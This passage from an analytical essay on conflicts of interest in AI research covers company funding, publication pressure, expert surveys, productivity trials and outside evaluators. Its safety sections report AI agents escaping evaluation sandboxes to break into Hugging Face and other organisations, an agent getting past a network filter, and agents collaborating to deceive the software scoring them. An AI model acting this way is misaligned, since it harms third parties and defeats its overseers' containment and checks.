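The paper's best-known comparison is less reliable. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from the past five years have at least h citations each. It was 570 for the 4,801 company-funded papers and 893 for the 25,190 papers with other funding. A company-funded paper therefore needed only 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with other funding needed 893, so the medians give a fairer comparison.

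Gnewuch and Ruas's other findings are weaker than their paper's title suggests. Company-funded papers favoured citing papers of their own kind, but the other two groups did so even more strongly, although Gnewuch and Ruas call company-funded research more insular. Company-funded papers cited only slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years, compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they misread a correlation of 0.133. The share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

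The citation gap has several possible explanations. Companies may fund researchers who are already successful. They also pay for tools that thousands of scientists use and cite, such as PyTorch, Meta's library for programming AI models. Acknowledgements are also an imperfect guide to funding. A company's own scientists may not acknowledge their employer, and the study would then count their paper as unfunded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta named more than 1,000 people it had funded, but a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money.

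Gnewuch and Ruas did not test whether company-funded papers reach conclusions that suit the companies. To find out, researchers could repeat Barnes and Bero's comparison using papers on one question about AI, such as whether it reduces employment.

### Publishing from inside Google and OpenAI

Companies have more direct control over their own scientists, who usually need permission to publish. In December 2020 Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". For papers on certain sensitive topics, they first had to consult the company's policy and public relations teams. Abdalla and Abdalla cite the report as evidence that companies influence academics too, because many university researchers write papers with Google's staff.

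Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI at Google, left the company that same month after a dispute over her research on the problems of language models. According to Williams, she said Google had fired her for resisting its efforts to suppress the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues present the firing as fact, but Google said she had resigned.

Google also said in 2020 that it had released more than 200 papers on responsible AI, but that number does not show whether reviewers had softened or blocked others.

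Similar complaints arose at OpenAI in 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises an investigation by WIRED magazine. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September and, according to WIRED's sources, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member had also left. Anonymous sources said the company had become reluctant to publish on harms such as job losses and preferred good news, such as a report that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

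OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that he did not want to avoid hard subjects. But he added that OpenAI was also the leading company putting AI into the world, and that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes".

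Friedlander's reply could be true without answering the complaint, because a larger team can still publish selectively. Kwon's message could mean that OpenAI should work on solutions as well as describe problems, or that it should consider the consequences before publishing. The evidence supports the claim that some insiders felt pressure, but the accusations come largely from unnamed people, and eWeek's account does not identify any research result that OpenAI withheld.

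Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained before Cunningham did. When he left in October 2024, he said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) connected several departures that year with OpenAI's changing position on safety. It also noted that the company had started as a research lab for safe AI but had come to need large sums of outside money, and had just raised $6.6 billion.

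### Where the tobacco comparison fails

AI has large benefits. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the structures of proteins, a problem biochemists had struggled with for half a century. A favourable claim about AI is therefore more likely to be true than a claim that cigarettes were safe, even before considering who makes it. But a company's own assurance adds little evidence if the company would have given it whether or not it was true.

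The harms of AI are also harder to establish. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it is much easier to point to a death from smoking than to show that an algorithm has damaged democracy. The evidence had largely settled the central question about cigarettes by 1964. "AI" covers everything from medical software to chatbots, and researchers can honestly disagree about most of its long-term effects.

Another difference is that AI companies study their own products' faults and publish some of the results, whereas the tobacco industry's committee funded almost no research that tested the main danger of smoking. AI companies test for some serious dangers, although they choose which ones. Chesterman and Loy cite a 2025 study by Strauss and colleagues, which found that corporate research concentrates on work that developers can do before release, such as testing models and making them behave as intended.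 Companies give less support to research on problems that appear in use, such as bias.

Dismissing company research altogether would mean losing much of what is known about the newest systems. A non-profit manager interviewed by Bo and colleagues worried that people trust company laboratories for having the best scientists, even though the companies gain from making their models look robust. Other interviewees valued the companies' talent and data, and one wanted companies that do risky research to adopt more academic standards. Most of the people surveyed worked at universities, so they may have been more willing to see faults in industry research than in their own.

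Companies have produced good science before. AT&T's Bell Labs contributed to at least nine Nobel Prizes. But Chesterman and Loy point out that its prize-winning work almost always involved academic partners, and that it drew on publicly funded basic science. Outsiders could examine and extend much of that work, which they cannot easily do when an AI company withholds its data and methods.

### Donors, critics and journalists

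Critics of technology companies have funders too. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American non-profit, published a report on academics who had received money from Google. Google objected that Oracle, a rival company, funded the campaign. Abdalla and Abdalla point out the irony that Google was making the same argument about funding that they make about Google. But they also take several of their own examples from the campaign's report, including one in which Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it. Readers can check the letter and the paper, so Oracle's money is a weak reason to doubt that example, though it is a better reason to question which academics the campaign chose to investigate.

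Donors who worry about AI can also fund selectively, by supporting researchers who already think it is dangerous. A donor who owns shares in an AI company, or would gain from regulation of its competitors, also has a financial conflict of interest.

Some researchers already see an imbalance. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that at a conference meant to bring different fields together, "the safety groups have money and presence". Bo and colleagues also cite critics who say that AI safety's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, have made the field too uniform and kept other people out. If these critics are right, this would be the kind of field-wide bias that Goldman thought a novice would struggle to detect. But one remark and the views of critics are not enough to establish it. A better test would compare what safety researchers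 with and without effective altruist donors conclude from the same evidence.

Companies and donors sometimes support the same work. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the latest AI Index, lists Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy among the Index's supporters. Open Philanthropy is a foundation that has funded AI safety research. The Index also worked with Schmidt Sciences, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. This support gives little reason to doubt the Index's figure for industry's share of models, because other researchers can count the models and see who made them. The supporters' interests could have more influence on which topics the Index covers and how much space each gets.

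Technology companies also fund journalism. Facebook announced in 2019 that it would put $300 million into journalism projects, and the Columbia Journalism Review had already described Facebook and Google as two of the world's biggest funders of journalism. Abdalla and Abdalla mention the money but offer no evidence that it changed any newspaper's reporting. As with medical journals and cigarette advertisements, a publication might avoid offending a funder without being told to. A donor who wants stricter rules for AI could have the same effect by funding reporters to cover AI's dangers.

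Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend that reporters ask scientists whether they have received money or resources from technology companies. Reporters should also ask about donors who favour regulation, and tell readers who pays for their own coverage of AI.

Mohamed Abdalla would go further. He told Williams that a central body could manage company money for elite universities and also distribute donors' money. He did not expect this to happen, because many senior computer scientists have close ties to the industry, and the first university to refuse direct funding would lose money that its rivals could still accept.

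## 2023 to 2026: AI developers' optimism and alarm about their own technology

AI developers make three hopeful claims about their technology: it will soon match or surpass people at most kinds of work, it will leave people better off, and its makers can keep it safe. Someone can believe one and doubt another. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, 68% thought that AI that outperformed humans at every task would be more likely to turn out well than badly. But nearly half of these optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

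The three kinds of claim also have separate track records. Anyone can check a forecast of AI systems' test scores next year within about a year. Finding out whether a tool makes workers more productive takes longer, and an assurance of safety can look sound for years until something goes wrong. A developer who has been right about what AI can do has earned some trust on that subject, but not yet on safety.

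### What the speakers stand to gain

Many of the people making these claims have a lot of money at stake. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the top AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. Employees own only part of that value, but those with shares would lose heavily if investors lost confidence in AI.

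The companies also need those investors. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One, a start-up founder, said the leading laboratories had to raise another $20 billion every year, which meant managing investors' expectations. More sceptical interviewees thought this gave the laboratories a reason to exaggerate what their systems could do.

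Status and belief also affect developers' judgement. A scientist who has spent a career on AI would find it painful to conclude that the work was useless or dangerous. In the valuation experiments, agents paid a fixed fee still favoured the side they had argued for, so taking away an employee's shares would probably not remove the bias.

People also choose these jobs because they are already hopeful. Researchers at AI companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often left universities to join them. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers expect AI to transform the world soon and 700 doubt it. If 20% of the believers and 5% of the doubters take jobs at AI companies, the companies will employ 60 believers and 35 doubters. Believers will then make up 63% of company researchers but only 30% of the profession, even though nobody has changed their mind. Their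 agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects who chose to work there, though they may still be right.

Sceptics also have incentives. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics who don't criticise come across as not knowing enough. A doctoral student said that anyone at a university who talked about AI rapidly improving itself risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". An academic could therefore play down AI's prospects to protect their reputation, much as a company researcher could exaggerate them for the sake of an investment.

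### Surveys of experts and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, both conducted in the second half of 2024. People counted as experts if they lived in the United States, worked on AI, and had presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. The full report (Pew Research Center, 2025) also separates experts at universities from those at companies.

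| | US adults | University experts | Company experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 55% | 63% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 45% | 54% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 75% | 80% |

University experts were 38 percentage points more likely than the public to expect a positive impact, while company experts were only 8 points more likely than university experts. The sample included about 670 university experts and 210 company experts, so chance alone could easily produce a 7-point gap. Working for a company therefore explains little of the difference between experts and the public.

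University experts have a stake in AI too. Three quarters of them expected to benefit from it themselves, and the Abdalla brothers found that most AI professors whose funding they could establish had some financial tie to a technology company. Experts also know more about AI than the public does, and a survey like this cannot separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of having more to gain.

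Experts' answers differed much more by employer when Pew asked about the companies themselves. McClain and colleagues report that 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of company experts. Company experts may know of precautions that outsiders don't see, or people who distrusted the companies may have declined to work for them. But a 21-point gap is a good reason not to rely on company employees alone to judge how responsible their employers are.

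Only 12% of the experts Pew identified answered the survey, and 74% of those who did were men. Of the men, 63% expected a positive impact, compared with 36% of the women. If equal numbers of men and women had answered, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its survey from April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Superforecasters were the most hopeful, at 69.8%. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation for their optimism, because they earned their name by predicting geopolitics rather than by building AI.

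The public was also far more hopeful in this survey than in Pew's. Opinion may have changed in the year and a half between the two surveys, but the institute's public panel consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. Pew recruited its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its survey is the better guide to what Americans think.

In its first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people in the AI industry. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This is evidence against the common belief that people in the industry expect faster progress than everyone else. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia,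 so employees of the leading companies could have been more optimistic without changing the industry's median much.

Field and colleagues, by contrast, found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. But they invited 182 people and interviewed 25, only seven of whom were current employees of those companies. They also used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the answers into categories. Together, the two studies suggest that any difference is confined to a few companies, but neither included enough of those companies' employees to be sure.

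The wording of a survey question can affect a forecast more than the choice of experts does. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Researchers gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, though the questions sound nearly equivalent. A company that wants to sound visionary can therefore quote the earlier date and a critic the later one, both citing real experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen.

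### Predictions of what AI will be able to do

Experts who don't share the leading AI companies' optimism have been too cautious in predicting results on recent tests of AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what the best score by an AI model would be on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and noted that experts had also done so on three earlier tests.

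One result on this test is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the expert forecast amounted to about two. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had already solved three different problems.

The same thing happened on another measure, however. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. When the institute began its survey in April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

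Company leaders have erred in the other direction at least once. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts that Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, suggested in late 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Four months after that date, the best model on METR's measure was still reliable only on tasks that take an expert an hour and a half. Musk hadn't called the outcome certain, but it was a poor forecast.

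Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, before Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years.

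The institute's experts expect a much longer wait. They put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with a median date of 2050 if it comes. But the institute's standard is demanding. An AI system on sale to customers must outperform a professional in the top 10% at 90% of the useful tasks in every occupation that is not mainly physical, for no more than five times the cost of the human. Altman did not define his term, so part of his disagreement with the experts may be about what AGI means.

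A group that expected faster progress predicted AI's test results more accurately. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, and too low on the companies' revenue. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that most of these forecasters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and that half expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030. Despite this optimism about capability, three quarters gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

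An outsider, then, has little reason to heavily discount the optimists' forecasts of near-term capability. Adjusting those forecasts toward the median expert's would have been misleading. Claims that AI will surpass all humans by a given year deserve more doubt, because the people making them rarely say what would prove them wrong, and most of their deadlines have not arrived.

### Measuring the benefits

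A model can get high scores on tests without making anyone's work faster. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%) (METR 2026). The programmers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average, which implies they believed it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

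These programmers had no obvious reason to flatter an AI company, but they were bad at judging how long the work would have taken without AI, perhaps because they remembered only doing it with AI. An AI company's employee who reports a large gain may be making the same honest mistake, and also has a financial interest in AI's success.

But the trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no change. METR thinks both estimates probably understate the gain, because many programmers would no longer work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those taking part held back some tasks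 they didn't want to do without it.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them, saving 20 hours out of 100, or 20%. If the programmer holds back three of those four tasks, the researchers see only seven tasks and measure a saving of 5 hours out of 70, or 7%. AI's benefit can therefore be hardest to measure for the people who gain most from it.

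Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. The difference makes sense because a researcher may use AI to build an elaborate chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart may not be worth a day's work.

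Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with good experiences may have been more willing to answer.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew that programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed, and METR tentatively attributes the staff's caution to this. In the lawsuit experiments, a general warning about bias did not help. Knowing about a measured error in one's own line of work may help more, although METR's staff may also have overcorrected or done work that AI helps with less.

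Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that AI coding tools had at least doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. He had to assume that the new code was as good as the old and no longer than it needed to be. If AI wrote twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold increase would be only fourfold. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, checked his mathematics but no second person did. The estimate therefore relies on Anthropic for both its data and its checking, and an outside estimate should rely less on a company with an interest in the result.

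Forecasts for the whole economy are even further apart. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu, cited in Fortune (2025), argues that AI will make only 4.6% of tasks in the American economy more efficient. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert falls between them, expecting white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030 instead of the 6.8% past trends suggest. None of these forecasts can be confirmed or ruled out yet. The trials and surveys suggest that AI's benefits to programmers are real and growing, but they also give good reason to lower any estimate based on people's impressions of their own speed.

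### Assurances of safety

Safety is harder to measure than capability, because when a precaution works, there is no visible result. Incidents in 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to judge developers' precautions. In July OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April.

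A company that lets a model practise hacking is assuring everyone else, at least implicitly, that the model cannot get out. At both companies this assurance was wrong, which doesn't mean anyone lied. Engineers who believed their test environment was secure would have run the tests whether or not it was, so outsiders could learn almost nothing about the danger from the decision to go ahead.

OpenAI paused some of its training, tightened its controls and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. By continuing to train, it implied that its controls were good enough. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This was far less serious than breaking into a company, but it was evidence that the controls were inadequate.

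These failures do not show that developers' assurances are always worthless. The companies run many tests, and nobody can calculate how often containment fails without knowing how many went as planned. A failure to contain a hacking test is also weak evidence of whether, for example, a chatbot gives safe medical advice. Both companies disclosed what had happened, although OpenAI had little choice about disclosing an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. Outside investigators have since examined some of the incidents.

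### Alarm from inside the industry

Some people who sell AI also warn that it is dangerous. In 2026 these warnings included a July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September essay by Amodei. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. That month an Anthropic researcher resigned before his shares had vested, warning that AI could kill everyone.

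Many people take such warnings more seriously than optimism because the speakers seem to be acting against their own interests. A cigarette company that called smoking deadly in 1954 would have been very persuasive. If insiders warn at the same rates as the paid expert in the earlier example, who warned about 30% of unsafe products and 5% of safe ones, their alarm should multiply a listener's estimate of the odds of danger by 6.

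Critics reply that alarm can be good for business. A warning that an AI may be powerful enough to overthrow us suggests that it is very capable, whereas a warning that a cigarette may kill you does not suggest a better cigarette. Investors can also infer from a warning that AI will replace a tenth of all workers that it can do those workers' jobs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims about AI may be made "with at least one eye on marketing". If insiders also raise the alarm 20% of the time when the product is safe, because doing so is profitable, the ratio falls to 1.5 (30 ÷ 20). A listener who began at even odds should then be only 60% sure of the danger instead of 86%.

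These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that even if the critics' argument is correct, it only weakens an alarm as evidence of danger. An alarm would be evidence of safety only if insiders raised it more often about safe products than about unsafe ones.

Warnings can also invite rules that suit established companies. Stigler would have expected an industry to seek regulation that hampers its rivals, and a large AI company can afford inspections that a small one cannot. An agreement to slow down might also protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei's proposals partly fit this pattern. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, which burdens the company and gives others a chance to find faults. An agreement on pace would restrict its competitors too, so asking for one is a much smaller sacrifice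 for Anthropic than slowing down alone.

The marketing explanation fits executives better than their staff. Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, and 20 of the 25 still named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. An anonymous researcher cannot attract customers or investors this way. The interviewees may have been unusually worried, since the team found some through papers on the subject and others through a training programme in AI safety. But the interviews make it hard to believe that the alarm is only marketing.

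Someone who resigns and gives up shares has a stronger claim to sincerity than an executive whose company is raising money. But sincere people can be wrong, and a large company has many employees who might resign. If a company has 3,000 employees, and each has a 0.1% chance of resigning in alarm even if its products are safe, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. A single resignation would therefore tell outsiders very little, however much the person gave up. Fifteen separate resignations would be much harder to explain if the products were safe, unless the employees had persuaded each other. A resigner who describes something specific that others can check gives better evidence than either one unexplained resignation or fifteen.

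The subject of an alarm also matters. When a company warns that its future models will be enormously powerful, it is also praising its products. Anthropic has given such warnings, but it has also admitted to setting up a test badly and breaching another organisation's systems. That admission is the better example of a statement against interest, because admitting incompetence doesn't help a company sell software to businesses.

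### Whether insiders know best

There is a good case for listening to insiders despite their interests, because they use new models months before anyone else and can see results that their companies do not publish. A former employee of a leading company told Field and colleagues that people inside had seen one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. Insiders' advantage may grow, since half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected such models to be released to the public.

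However, people with access to the relevant information can still miss a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had the agents' records, but Hugging Face, as the victim, had a more pressing reason to look for an intruder.

Expertise does not guarantee better forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The questions covered several fields, so AI specialists may still have had an advantage on those about AI.

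Insiders are most useful on matters only they can observe, such as how a model behaved in a recent test. They have less advantage in predicting how AI will affect employment by 2030, which depends on thousands of businesses they have never worked in. They have both the best information about whether their own company is careful enough and the largest stake in the answer, so outsiders need a way to check what they say.

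## 2024 to 2026: outside evaluators, auditors and regulators of AI

Several organisations outside the AI companies test models, investigate incidents or write rules for the industry. How far the public can rely on them depends partly on who pays them. But an evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the company for permission to examine a model. The company may also choose what the evaluator investigates, or have the right to remove parts of the findings before anyone else reads them.

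### The FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed and signed confidentiality agreements. Epoch told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. A model that has seen the answers can score well without being any better at mathematics, so the test was only useful if the problems stayed secret.

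On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed it had solved 25% of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath test. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support. In January 2025 a user of the internet forum LessWrong complained, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who had worked on the test had not known about the funding.

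Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. According to Epoch, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch, and OpenAI gave it in time for the o3 announcement.

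Epoch has given differing accounts of what it was allowed to tell the mathematicians. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote on LessWrong that the contract specifically prevented it from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch's later statement said the agreement had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both can be true if Epoch was allowed to say that an AI company was the sponsor but not to name the company. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor about the sponsor, but Besiroglu said it told only some of them, and not systematically.

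The accounts of the 50 reserved problems differ too. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician said his team was still developing it. He personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems the company had not seen. No outsider had tested o3 on such problems when OpenAI announced the 25%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. A contributor pointed out that outsiders would have trouble checking even a written promise. A company can also benefit from a test without training on it. If its researchers try ten versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, they are gradually fitting the model to the test. OpenAI could do this as often as it liked, while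 its rivals had to ask Epoch for a score.

The reserved problems are a partial safeguard. A model that can solve 25% of such problems should solve 12 or 13 of the 50, but by chance it could easily solve anywhere from 7 to 18. A model that can solve only 15% should solve 7 or 8, which is within that range. Testing on the reserved problems would therefore reveal a score that was almost entirely fake, but could easily miss one inflated by ten percentage points.

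Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding and access to data to the public, and to future contributors before they start work. Its *Our funding* now lists its larger paid projects, including work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. In 2026 OpenAI also paid Epoch for an audit of the FrontierMath data. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners. It also says it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which give it a small stake in the industry's success.

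Most of Epoch's money comes from donors, mainly Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. It gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in donations with published amounts. This protects Epoch from losing its income if an AI company dislikes a result, but it also means Epoch would find it much harder to disappoint Coefficient Giving than to disappoint OpenAI.

Epoch's disclosure is more useful than the one in the coin experiments because it identifies a specific advantage, OpenAI's access to most of the solutions. Readers can therefore look for scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

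### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

An evaluator can also protect readers by controlling how it presents a result. ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the latest test and published two scores. Astra scored 62.7% with the setup ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing context, the information available to a model as it works.

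The model was the same both times, so the 37-point gap came from the software around it. Both scores are correct. Someone who uses Astra with OpenAI's tools may care more about the 99.9%, while someone comparing it with a rival needs both models tested under the same conditions. If ARC Prize had published only the higher score, readers would have compared it with other companies' scores from the standard setup and overestimated Astra's lead. A drug company gains a similar advantage by testing its product against too low a dose of a competitor's.

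OpenAI still advertised the better score, but because the evaluator published both, journalists and customers could see what the company had left out. They could not have seen this if OpenAI had commissioned the test and owned the results. In this case, the evaluator's control over publication mattered more than any estimate of OpenAI's bias could have.

### METR's money and access

METR, which measured how much AI speeds up programmers, has stricter funding rules than Epoch. METR says it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law.

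However, AI companies give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for the use of their models. METR uses them for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It also competes with the companies for staff. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research and could otherwise work at an AI laboratory. Some of its staff may therefore hope to work for a company they are assessing, as auditors and bank regulators sometimes do.

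METR depends on AI companies mainly for access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that it had carried out informal evaluations for several companies, but that none had formally committed to giving it access. A company that can refuse access in the future can have some influence over METR even if it doesn't pay for the current evaluation.

Access also comes with secrecy. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about unreleased models or which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. Companies would probably not give METR access without these rules. But if such an evaluation never led to a publication, outsiders might not learn that it had happened.

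After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they were not paid. The investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, which *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes as the period OpenAI defined as in scope.

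The investigation had narrow terms. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, readers of the full report pointed out that the team could answer only seven set questions, and that the agents had been active before and after the week under investigation. The original plan allowed two days, and OpenAI invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate. The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI said it had locked its own researchers out of that model too.

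There was far too much material for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts. One of these models had played a minor part in the incident. OpenAI paid for the tokens the team used, which were worth roughly $400,000. In at least one case, the AI's summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators caught this and found no evidence that the AI had done it deliberately, but they could not have reread everything to look for similar mistakes.

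OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators stated, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is a useful precaution because a company could not hide a damaging finding without letting the investigators tell the public that something important was missing.

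The report is independent in some sense, although one reader concluded that nobody should call it that. Its investigators described agents working together for days to deceive the software that scored them, which reflects badly on OpenAI. Damaging findings deserve considerable trust when the company could have removed them, but the absence of a finding is much weaker evidence that there was nothing to find. If the investigators were not allowed to ask whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, readers cannot tell from the report whether such a pattern exists.

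The same reader compared OpenAI's terms unfavourably with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

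METR has published a policy on conflicts of interest, and so has Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Evaluators can adopt such rules on their own, but they cannot give themselves a right of access to a company.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

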